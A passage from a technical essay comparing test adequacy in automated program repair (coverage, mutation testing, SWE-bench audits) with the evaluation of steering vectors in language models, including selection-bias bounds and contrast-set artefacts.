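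Testing every input is both reliable and valid. But there are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to choose three 32-bit whole numbers, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all. A short list of tests can be enough if we know something else about the program. Suppose a median function only compares its three inputs with one another and returns one of them. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and such a function treats all inputs in the same order alike, so passing 13 tests, one for each order, proves it correct. The proof depends on that assumption, which a function that always returns 2 breaks. Nobody has a comparable assumption for a language model, so passing any practical number of prompts is evidence that a steering vector works but doesn't prove it.

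Elaine Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) lists properties that any sensible standard of "enough tests" should have. For at least some programs, the standard should accept tests that don't cover every input, or it would be useless. Two programs with identical outputs may also need different tests under such a standard, because they reach those outputs in different ways. So tests that were adequate for a buggy program may be inadequate for the patched one, which contains new code. Weyuker also held that tests adequate for each of two parts may be inadequate for the combination. Likewise, prompts that test an unsteered model well may miss the ways a steering vector can break it, and two vectors that work separately may interfere with each other.

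### Coverage and mutation testing

In practice, programmers often judge tests by coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Here is the median function with its bug corrected:

```
def median(a, b, c):
    if a <= b <= c or c <= b <= a:
        return b
    if b <= a <= c or c <= a <= b:
        return a
    return c
```

The three original tests, (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2), run every line and take both outcomes of each if-statement, so they have full line and branch coverage.

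Mutation testing checks the tests more directly. A tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small fault, and counts how many fail at least one test. Each mutant below lacks one of the four comparisons. The right answer is 2 in every column.

| Comparison removed | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a <= b <= c` | **3** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
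| `c <= b <= a` | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| `b <= a <= c` | 2 | **3** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `c <= a <= b` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** |

The original tests miss two of the four mutants despite full coverage. The one without `c <= a <= b` is the same program as the patch that broke (5, 8, 1). Adding (3, 2, 1) and (2, 3, 1) to the tests catches both mutants. But a function that always returns 2 also passes all five tests, so tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. Some mutants are also impossible to catch. For example, changing `b <= a <= c` to `b < a <= c` makes no difference, because the function has already returned whenever a and b are equal.

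A stricter kind of coverage, which requires every comparison to come out both true and false, would have revealed the gap in these tests. But no kind of coverage measures whether a test checks the output. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a bug in a chart-drawing library, which raised an error when a chart had no data. A repair tool made the drawing method return immediately, so it never drew anything. The patch passed because the tests checked only that the method raised no error.

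In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared the coverage of 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs with the share of mutants each suite caught. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation was only low to moderate. This result matters only if mutants are a fair substitute for real faults, which René Just, Darioush Jalali and colleagues tested using 357 real faults in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). Suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after allowing for coverage, although the usual mutants did not represent every fault.

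SWE-ABS, the stricter set of tests that lowered agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues first had a language model write extra tests, which rejected at least one previously passing patch on 190 of the 500 problems. Adding tests for relevant lines that the extra tests had not run raised this to only 198. The team then had the model write mutants (plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix) and more tests to reject the mutants that still passed, which raised the number to 251.

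### Generated tests and the missing right answer

A test generator can easily produce new inputs, but it has no independent way to determine the right outputs. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem.

Many test generators run the program and record its output as the expected result. In the 2018 study that divided inputs into $I_{bug}$ and $I_{correct}$, Yu and colleagues show the danger with an addition function that wrongly subtracts when its first input is 10. For the input (5, 5), the generator records 10, which is correct. For (10, 8), it records 2, so any patch that passes the resulting test must keep the bug.

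Yu and colleagues tried to remove such tests. They gave generated tests one at a time to Nopol, a tool that repairs faulty conditions in Java programs. They dropped any test that kept Nopol from finding a patch in the time allowed, because that test probably contradicted the human-written ones. Nopol could patch 42 of the 224 bugs in the experiment. Nineteen of its original patches caused regressions, and the generated tests reduced the regressions in 16 of them. Thirteen of the original patches were incomplete fixes, and the generated tests improved two, made two worse and left nine unchanged.

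The results differ because of where the expected outputs come from. Recording the buggy program's output as the expected answer guards against regressions on inputs it handles correctly, but records a wrong answer for every input it gets wrong. Filtering can remove some of those wrong answers but cannot supply the right ones. When the team later checked the patches with expected outputs taken from the developers' fixes, 14 wrong patches still passed every generated test.

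Testing a steered model against a record of the unsteered model's replies would have the same problem. The comparison would show what the vector had broken, but on prompts where the model used to fail, a corrected reply would be marked wrong because it differed from the old one.

### Checks that need no right answer

Crashing and mishandling memory are wrong whatever a program's correct output is. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) uses this fact in a checker called Opad. Opad makes new inputs by randomly altering old ones and runs both the buggy and the patched program on them. It rejects the patch if the patched program crashes where the buggy one did not, or makes more memory errors.

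Opad filtered out 321 (75%) of 427 overfitting patches for large C programs. But 248 of the 321 were for a single bug in an image library, for which it caught every overfitting patch. On the remaining bugs it caught 73 of 179 (41%).

It also rejected correct patches for three bugs, including that same image-library bug. The correct patch for that bug let the program run past the point where it used to stop, and the program then hit an older, unrelated fault. SPR, a repair tool that tries candidate patches in turn until one passes, correctly fixed 11 bugs without Opad and 12 with Opad's crash checks. Adding the memory checks lowered the total to 10, because they rejected correct patches for two bugs that SPR had previously fixed.

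How well checks like these work also depends on the setting. Xiong and colleagues tried Opad's approach on 110 wrong patches to Java programs. It caught none with up to 20 new tests per patch and three with up to 50, probably because Java prevents most memory errors. For a steered model, the nearest equivalent is to check that its replies are still fluent. That would catch a vector strong enough to garble the text, but not one that led to fluent wrong answers.

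Xiong and colleagues' own method compares how a program runs before and after the patch. They reasoned that a correct patch should barely change what happens on tests that already passed, and should change more on tests that failed. They recorded the sequence of statements that each test runs and defined the distance between two sequences $a$ and $b$ as

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|\text{LCS}(a,b)|}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

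where LCS is the longest sequence that one can get from both by deleting items. If a test runs statements 1, 2, 3, 4 before the patch and 1, 2, 5 after it, the longest common sequence is 1, 2 and the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

Correct patches changed how the program ran on passing tests by an average distance of 0.02, and on failing tests by 0.19. For wrong patches, the averages were 0.25 and 0.33. The method also generates new inputs and labels each one as probably passing or failing, based on the existing test it most resembles. It rejected 62 of the 110 wrong patches and none of the 29 correct ones. But when Xiong and colleagues tried it on 194 patches written by developers, it rejected 16, all of which substantially changed the path the program takes.

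Later results were worse. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the evidence in this field, describes a reassessment in which the method rejected 210 of 493 wrong patches but also three of ten correct ones. It also covers a study in which researchers used the method to filter the output of ten repair tools, and the number of cases in which a tool's top-ranked patch was correct fell from 176 to 127.

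### Comparison with a trusted fix, and human review

Once a developer has fixed a bug, the fixed program can supply the right output for any input. Ye and colleagues generated almost 4.5 million tests in this way and ran them on 638 patches from 14 repair tools. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled overfitting (72%). An older tool, DiffTGen, caught 143 of the same 381, partly because it compares only the values a program returns, while the newer tests also compare the errors the program raises.

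The tests also failed 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of these patches were wrong and the other six failures were false alarms. Three of the false alarms happened because the developer's fix was imperfect or contained an optimisation that a correct patch does not need. Others came from inputs that the program was never meant to receive.

One kind of test is not enough, even with a trusted fix to compare against. Wu and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues' comparison with the developers' fixes missed 23 of the 68 SWE-bench patches that failed the projects' other tests. Wu and colleagues also point out that a trusted fix exists only after a bug has been fixed. Someone patching a new bug needs another source of right answers, such as a written specification or a maintainer's judgement.

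People can judge what a bug report meant, which a generator can't, but they make mistakes and disagree. The ten mislabelled patches that Ye and colleagues found came from evaluations of six of the 14 tools, usually done by the tools' own authors. Yu and colleagues found that three of five Nopol patches in an earlier study had also been wrongly judged correct. In a later study by Le and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, and all five agreed for only 118 patches (62%).

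### Tests that reject correct fixes

A set of tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that the problem description never mentioned. A further 5.1% had other faults.

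One narrow test, for a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that calls the function anything else fails. Tests can also be too wide. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests for all three.

About 82 of the audited problems had serious faults. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest.

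Tests that are too strict can also reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description does not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

Strengthening a weak set of tests can also make it reject correct patches. SWE-ABS has two safeguards against this. It uses a language model to look for tests that depend on the wording or internal details of the developers' fix, and it generates mutants that are still correct and loosens any test that rejects them. Yu and colleagues still found tests tied to the developers' fix in 53 of the 500 problems when they read the results. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out the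 53 problems reduces the count to 1,683, which lowers the share of passing patches rejected from 20% to 15%. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of problems, which, as Wu and colleagues note, differs from the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests accept incorrect patches and how often they reject correct ones. They collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 problems, using each benchmark's official tests to classify them. Twelve combinations of language model and agent software then wrote their own tests from the bug reports. The tests by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches on average but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. Those by Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting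 76.47% of the correct ones.

The usual check on a generated test is that it fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' fix. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests did this for 59.29% of the problems. They also accepted all the other correct patches and rejected all the incorrect ones for only 9.21% of the problems, the best result of the twelve. That standard is demanding because each problem has on average about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches, and Lu and colleagues had left out the easiest problems.

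In one example from Lu and colleagues, a web server could not start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6 Sol's test passed the usual check. Unlike the official tests, however, it ignored the order of the addresses and required an error when the setting was empty. The bug report specifies neither behaviour, so the disagreement doesn't establish which test was wrong. Some of the errors that Lu and colleagues count may therefore be faults in the official tests.

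### Requirements for a test of any fix

Wu and colleagues found that researchers variously call a patch "correct" when it passes chosen tests, passes a wider set, matches a developer's fix or satisfies a reviewer. They propose recording where the tests came from, who saw them, what behaviour they cover, where the right answers came from, whether the tests ran properly, and how reviewers settled disputed cases. Checking how the tests ran matters because, in one study they include, correcting the way SWE-bench Verified read its test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches. Nobody has yet tested whether keeping such records leads to better decisions, but each item addresses a fault that researchers have found in practice.

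Most of this applies to fixes of any kind, including steering vectors:

- Keep the test cases and the results on them from whoever builds, tunes or selects the fix. Choosing between two versions by their scores on hidden cases makes those cases part of the tuning, even if nobody has read them.
- Test cases where the failure occurred, new cases of the same failure, and cases that worked before. Report each group separately, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another.
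- For cases that used to fail, get the right answer from somewhere other than the unfixed system. Its old behaviour is a fair standard only where it was right.
- Try the test on fixes that are known to be bad, including crude ones that always give the same answer or suppress a behaviour altogether. If they pass, the test is too weak.
- Try it on good behaviour that differs from the expected answer in wording or approach. If that fails, the test is too strict.
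- Have people read a sample of both the passes and the failures. Count the cases they can't settle separately, instead of forcing them into one group or the other.
- Run the same cases before and after the fix, and say what each percentage is a percentage of.

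## How a steering vector could overfit, in theory

A program repair tool generates candidate patches and uses tests to choose one. Similarly, an engineer tuning a steering vector tries combinations of direction, layer and strength, and chooses one by its score on a set of prompts. In a typical search, described in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) computed a vector at each of 22 layers for each behaviour, tried five strengths per layer, and kept whichever of the 110 combinations scored highest on 50 prompts.

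The direction can vary too. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build contrast sets for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Trying all seven in a search like Hundia's would give 770 candidates.

Patch searches are usually larger than steering searches. Qi and colleagues report tens of thousands of candidate patches per bug for GenProg and similar tools, and fewer than 1,700 for Kali. Repair tools also accept only patches that pass every test, while a steering search usually keeps the highest-scoring candidate, even if it scores only 35 out of 50. Some steering searches, like GenProg, stop at the first candidate that is good enough. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026)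 ended its searches early if a vector scored at least 90 out of 100 for the desired writing style and 75 for coherence.

### The best score in a search is partly luck

Suppose a search tries $k$ candidate vectors and none changes the model's true success rate. Each still changes some replies, so on a small set of prompts some will score higher than others by chance. The search keeps the vector with the highest score, and that score will tend to be above the true rate.

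The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) prove a limit on how far above. Let $X_i$ be candidate $i$'s score minus its true success rate, and let $\sigma$ measure how much such a score varies by chance. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than in a bell curve of width $\sigma$, or more exactly that the average of $e^{sX_i}$ is at most $e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $s$. Then, for any positive $s$,

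$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{s\max X_i}\right] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{sX_i}\right] \;\le\; k\,e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, which makes the exponential of an average no larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the third uses the assumption about errors. Taking logarithms and dividing by $s$ gives

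$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \;\le\; \frac{\ln k}{s} + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $s = \sqrt{2\ln k}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$. So the best score exceeds the truth by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ on average.

For example, a search over 32 layers and 10 strengths has 320 candidates, so $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ is about 3.4. If the true success rate is 50%, a score on 50 prompts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50}$, or 7.1 percentage points, and the bound is about 24 points. With 500 prompts, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 points and the bound to about 8.

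If the 320 candidates were independent, the best of them would get about 35 of the 50 prompts right on average, which is close to the bound. A search through useless vectors would therefore typically end with one that appeared to raise accuracy from 50% to 70%.

The number of prompts affects the bound much more than the number of candidates. Going from 110 candidates to 11,000 raises the bound by only about 40%, while using ten times as many prompts cuts it by more than two thirds. Steering searches try fewer candidates than patch searches, but that does little to prevent overfitting if they also use few prompts.

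Real candidates are not independent. A vector at layer 14 probably changes many of the same replies as one at layer 15, and doubling a weak push may change few more. The bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume independence, but the actual inflation is lower. If all the candidates behaved identically, there would be none. But the bound grows so slowly with $k$ that only very strong correlation would eliminate the problem. If the 320 candidates behaved like only ten independent ones, the bound would still be 15 points.

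*Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes* (2026) states that even if some candidates really work, the best score exceeds the best candidate's true value by at most the same $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$ on average. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will win regardless of chance variation, and the inflation should be small. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, make this precise with the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2I}$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the scores and the choice. It measures how much the choice depends on chance variation in the scores. Picking the highest-scoring of $k$ equally good independent candidates makes $I$ equal to $\ln k$, which recovers the earlier bound.

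If the engineer measures the chosen vector on fresh prompts, both $I$ and the inflation are zero. Hundia and colleagues did this, reporting accuracy on 50 prompts they had not used to choose the vector. If they had instead reported the score on the prompts they chose with, the bound on the inflation would have been 22 points. A fresh test corrects the reported score but not the choice, so the search may still have passed over a better candidate that happened to score lower on the prompts used for choosing.

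Using fewer candidates helps with both problems. Hundia and colleagues rank layers by how well the two halves of the contrast set separate along the vector, measured as the distance between their means divided by their typical spread. This ranking uses no tuning prompts. On multiple-choice questions, searching only the top three layers took 15 runs instead of 110 and achieved a median of 97% of the full search's improvement.

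Layer choices in *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, may partly reflect luck. For one behaviour in a small Qwen model, the layers selected for five methods were 11, 11, 15, 21 and 25, and the validation scores all lay between 0.835 and 0.864. But the methods compute their vectors differently, so their best layers may really differ.

### When the contrast set differs in more than one way

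A vector computed as a mean difference can also pick up unintended differences before any search begins, because it captures everything that separates the two halves of the contrast set on average. If replies with the behaviour are also longer, more formal or more often labelled A, the vector will contain some of that as well.

We can write the difference between the two activations in pair $i$ as $t + c_i a + \varepsilon_i$, where $t$ is the intended trait, $a$ is an artefact such as the answer letter, $c_i$ is how much of the artefact the pair contains, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the random part towards zero and leaves $t + \bar{c}\,a$, where $\bar{c}$ is the average of the $c_i$. The artefact cancels if it points one way in half the pairs and the other way in the rest. If it points the same way in most of them, adding more pairs of the same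 kind will not remove it. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) found that extra examples helped little beyond about 80 to 100.

The engineer's fix for disputed answers illustrates the effect an artefact can have. We can simplify her questions to two options, A and B, and treat an activation as only two numbers, $(x, y)$. The model's leaning towards keeping its original answer is $x$, which is negative when it leans towards switching. Its leaning towards the letter A is $y$, which is negative when it leans towards B. If the original answer was A, the model replies A when $x + y$ is positive. If it was B, keeping it means replying B, so the model replies A when $-x + y$ is positive.

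A challenge from the user puts the activation at (−1, 0), so the unsteered model always switches. Suppose A was the right answer to all 50 of her questions. Then every ending that keeps the right answer gives A, and every ending that switches gives B. If their mean activations are (1, 2) and (0, 0), the vector is (1, 2), which pushes twice as hard towards "say A" as towards "keep your answer". The table compares it with the clean vector (1, 0), both at strength 2. Wrong answers are in bold.

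| Situation | Right answer | Unsteered | Steered with (1, 2) | Steered with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged (all 50 tuning prompts) | A | **B** | A | A |
| Challenged | B | **A** | **A** | B |
| Not challenged, starting at (1, 0) | B | B | **A** | B |

The contaminated vector passes all 50 tests. When the right answer is B, though, it doesn't fix challenged answers, and it breaks unchallenged ones that the model used to get right. Changing the strength doesn't fix this, because at strength $\alpha$ the leaning towards A in the second row is $1 + \alpha$, which is always positive. If B had been the right answer to half the questions, the letter differences would have cancelled and left the clean vector.

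Testing on fresh prompts would not reveal this fault if they came from the same source and A was always the correct answer to them too. It would remove the score inflation caused by the search, but the vector would still score perfectly.

Researchers have measured answer-letter biases in real steering vectors. Hundia and colleagues guarded against them by making the option that shows the behaviour equally likely to be A or B. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which builds contrast sets from lists of associated words, guards against length artefacts by dropping any pair of lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.

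*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that contamination matters, because it deliberately skewed the training data. For ten concepts from a steering benchmark, it compared two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of related topics. With the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, so the topic made up most of the vector. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Subtracting the topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the drop.

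That remedy requires knowing what the artefact is, but Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that does not. It compares examples of the target concept with those of many other concepts, and keeps only the directions in which the target varies more than the others do. It scored 0.543 on the skewed set without any topic labels. Hundia's measure of separation does not protect against artefacts in this way, since an artefact that cleanly separates the halves of the contrast set would also give a layer a high score.

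The pattern of a model's errors can also contaminate a steering vector. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a small Llama model whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model never answered "contradiction". It accepted, for example, that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the difference between cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. But nearly all the right ones were entailments and all the wrong ones were contradictions, so the vector could encode the difference between the two labels instead of the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning.

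The vector corrected every contradiction when it was applied only to contradictions. It also cut accuracy on 500 entailments from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called most of them contradictions. Adding a constant to the label's score produced the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning tests. The damage to the entailments may have been avoidable. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength corrected the contradictions without harming the entailments, but their results show perfect accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, below the 1.5 they chose.

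Luck and contamination can affect the same vector. Subbiah and colleagues chose layers and strengths using five questions from the set that supplied their contrast examples, and the same language model judged the examples, the tuning and the results. They present those results as a best case. With five questions and only ten candidates, the bound on inflation from luck is 48 points out of 100 if scores vary as widely as possible. The vectors often had less effect on emails and summaries, but the tuning may not be the only reason, because the tasks also changed.

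### Objections to the comparison

A code patch can contain an if-statement that checks for one test input and returns the expected answer. A plain steering vector can't do this, since it is the same for every prompt, and it seems to have little capacity to memorise 50 prompts. Braun argues that vectors are too simple to represent many behaviours well.

This is a good reason to doubt that steering vectors memorise individual prompts, but they can still overfit through luck or contamination, neither of which requires memorisation. The 24-point bound applies to candidates of any complexity, and the artefact in the example above took up a single number. A simple fix can also be wrong. `return 2` is simpler than a correct median function, and most of GenProg's wrong patches amounted to one deletion. A vector that can't make a model keep only its correct answers may still make it keep all its answers,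 which is roughly what Ook Lee's vector did. Steering fixes are therefore likely to fail mainly by being too broad, and less often by working only on the exact prompts used to tune them.

Vectors can also hold more information than this objection suggests. Subbiah and colleagues cite 2022 work by Subramani and others that used steering vectors to recover whole sentences from a model. Conditional steering also adds a detector, which gives the engineer more settings to fit.

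A mean-difference vector can still overfit the tuning prompts, because its layer and strength are usually chosen using them, and the selection effect needs only those choices. The direction itself can't fit the prompts, since the subtraction that produces it never uses them. Some methods, however, also fit the direction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains its vectors on example replies, adjusting them step by step as one would adjust a model's weights.

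The objection is strongest when researchers fix every other choice in advance. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) places its vectors just past the middle layer of every model. It sets the strength once, using one small model and one set of mathematics problems, and reuses it everywhere else. This leaves very little room for luck in the other models' results. Fixing these choices does not reduce contamination, which comes from the contrast set.

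"Overfitting" makes little sense for some steering targets, because nobody has written down the right behaviour. A median function has a correct output for every input, but there is no agreed amount of flattery. In such cases it is better to say that a vector changed the behaviour than that it repaired it. But many targets do have right answers, including type annotations and disputed multiple-choice questions. Software often lacks a full specification too, which is why Wang and colleagues could not settle whether many of the SWE-bench patches they examined were correct. A fix can still be bad when the specification is missing, but it is harder to recognise as bad.

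The last difference is that a test passes or fails, while steering changes probabilities by degrees. Braun reports that the size of the effect varies across prompts, and that steering can push some prompts the wrong way even when it helps on average. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the right answer by 20 points on 80 prompts and lowers it by 20 points on 20 others. The average gain is 12 points, even though a fifth of the prompts got worse. The selection bound covers these graded scores because it applies to any score with fixed upper and lower limits.

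The code researchers' yes-or-no label is a poor fit for steering, though. Le and colleagues counted a single failed held-out test as overfitting, and by that standard almost every steering vector would overfit. It is more useful to ask how often a vector fails and on which kinds of prompt.

### Can a fix be a repair if the weights stay the same?

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, so one could argue that it only covers up the real fault. If that means steering can't be a repair, the same standard should apply to ordinary software, where there is a well-studied case to check.

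*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patches Windows programs while they run, without access to their source code. During normal runs, ClearView records properties that always hold at particular instructions, such as a limit on some value in memory. Monitors then stop the program if it writes outside the memory set aside for it or jumps to code it should not run. When the same attack returns, ClearView checks which recorded properties the attack violates. It then tries patches that restore a violated property, by changing a stored value or redirecting the program, and keeps the patch that best prevents further failures and crashes.

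This is similar to conditional steering. Both change a system's internal state while it runs, but only when a condition holds, and both leave the underlying program or weights unchanged.

The US defence research agency DARPA hired an outside team to attack the web browser Firefox while ClearView protected it. The team developed ten attacks, and ClearView blocked them all. For seven of them, it also found a patch that let the browser keep working through the attack. With changes to its configuration, ClearView found patches for two more.

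Qi and colleagues, who had found few correct patches from GenProg, later reviewed ClearView's. They agreed that it had successfully patched nine of the ten vulnerabilities, and judged at least four of the nine patches correct. The patched browser also correctly handled 57 harmless web pages that the attackers had picked and that were new to ClearView. ClearView was meant only to keep the program running, and for some attacks the correct output is unclear. "Successfully patched" is therefore a weaker claim than "correct", but the four correct patches show that a fix can repair a program without changing its source code.

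Perkins and colleagues define a defect as a mistake in the source code, an error as something the program does wrong as it runs, such as computing a bad value, and a failure as an error that someone can observe. ClearView corrects the error before it becomes a failure. It leaves the defect for the program's maintainers to fix and reports what it found to them. In a language model, the defect would be in the weights, the error would be in the activations, and the failure would be the wrong reply. A steering vector that reliably corrected the activations would be a repair in the same sense as ClearView's correction, for as long as it stayed in place.

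ClearView had advantages that a steering vector lacks. Its monitors never flagged a normal run as a failure, and nobody has such a monitor for sycophancy. Its patches act only when the program breaks a property that held in every normal run observed, whereas even conditional steering relies on a fitted threshold. ClearView also monitored its patches after installing them and removed any that caused crashes or failed to stop the attack.

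## Evidence from new prompts and new settings

A steering vector could do well on its tuning prompts through luck or through artefacts in its contrast set. To see how often this happens, researchers make a vector from one set of prompts and test it on another. The new prompts may be fresh questions from the same source, the same questions with added instructions, or a different task. Some vectors fail after mild changes, while others keep working in settings very different from the original, so steering doesn't always get worse as the prompts become less familiar.

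### Fresh questions from the same source

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues made vectors for 40 behaviours in two older chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the behaviours came from a collection of two-option questions written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each behaviour. They made each vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the other 50%, so the results are not inflated by choosing and scoring on the same prompts.

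They measured the gap between the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour and its score for the other answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they call steerability, is how much the gap grows for each unit of strength. If the gap is −1 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the slope is 2.

For every behaviour, the slope varied widely between questions. On some questions it was negative, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended answer. For several behaviours this happened on almost half the questions, so those vectors probably hadn't captured the behaviours they were made for. A negative slope doesn't always change the answer, since a gap that shrinks from 5 to 4 still favours the same option. For many behaviours, steering had little effect on the median question.

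Part of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had made the intended answer equally likely to be A or B, which should cancel the letter out of the vector. Many vectors still worked much better when the intended answer had one particular label, and that label differed between behaviours. Suppose a vector widens the gap by 3 when the intended answer is B but narrows it by 1 when it is A. The average gain on a balanced set of questions is 1, so the vector appears to work, but it steers the model away from the intended answer whenever that answer is A. The labels explained much of the variation between questions for some behaviours, while most of it remained unexplained for others. Balancing the contrast set is still worth doing, but it doesn't make the effect of steering independent of the labels.

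Braun studied why some behaviours are much harder to steer than others, using 36 of these question sets and the same Llama model. Each vector came from 250 questions and was tested on 500 others. Vectors worked better, and pushed the model the wrong way on fewer questions, when the activation differences within the contrast set pointed in similar directions. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and one pair of examples differs by (1, 0) and another by (−1, 0.2). The average difference is (0, 0.1), which is at right angles to the first difference and almost at right angles to the second, so the vector represents neither pair. Vectors also worked better when the two halves of the contrast set separated cleanly along the vector.

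An engineer can check both properties before running any tests, because they depend only on the contrast set. If a vector does badly on this check, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to improve it, since most vectors changed direction very little beyond 150 pairs. But all of Braun's test questions came from the same source as the contrast set, so the thesis doesn't show whether either property predicts success on unfamiliar prompts.

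### The same questions with new instructions

Tan and colleagues also instructed the model to show more or less of a behaviour. They put these instructions either in the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message. They then made vectors from one kind of prompt and applied them to another.

Behaviours that were easy to steer on familiar prompts were mostly easy to steer on the changed ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is fairly good news for steering, but it only concerns the order of the behaviours, and the effects were weaker on average on the changed prompts, especially in Qwen.

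Some prompts are hard to steer with any vector. To allow for this, Tan and colleagues divided the old vector's slope on the new prompts by the slope of a vector made from the new prompts. A ratio of 0.6 means the old vector has 60% of the new one's effect. The ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved differently on the old and new prompts, but the correlation was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. If the pattern is real, it is inconvenient, because people often want steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

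### The same method on other models

Tan and colleagues found that the two models mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on familiar prompts. They concluded that steerability depends mainly on the set of questions, but two models are a small sample. A much larger comparison found big differences between models, although it tested other methods.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three techniques on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. None of the techniques uses contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour, so the results are only indirect evidence about the vectors discussed so far.

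Two of the techniques are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. A model given "hot, cold; big, small; tall," will usually continue with "short". Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. To make a function vector, researchers record the outputs of selected heads while the model processes prompts like this one, average each head's outputs, and add the averages together. Adding this vector to the activations should make the model produce opposites without any examples. A task vector is a whole activation taken from such a prompt, and it replaces the model's activation at one layer.

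Da Silva and colleagues used 11 word tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared each vector's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when its prompt contained five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached a given fraction of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | Half | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
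| Function vector, full search | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 35% | 16% |

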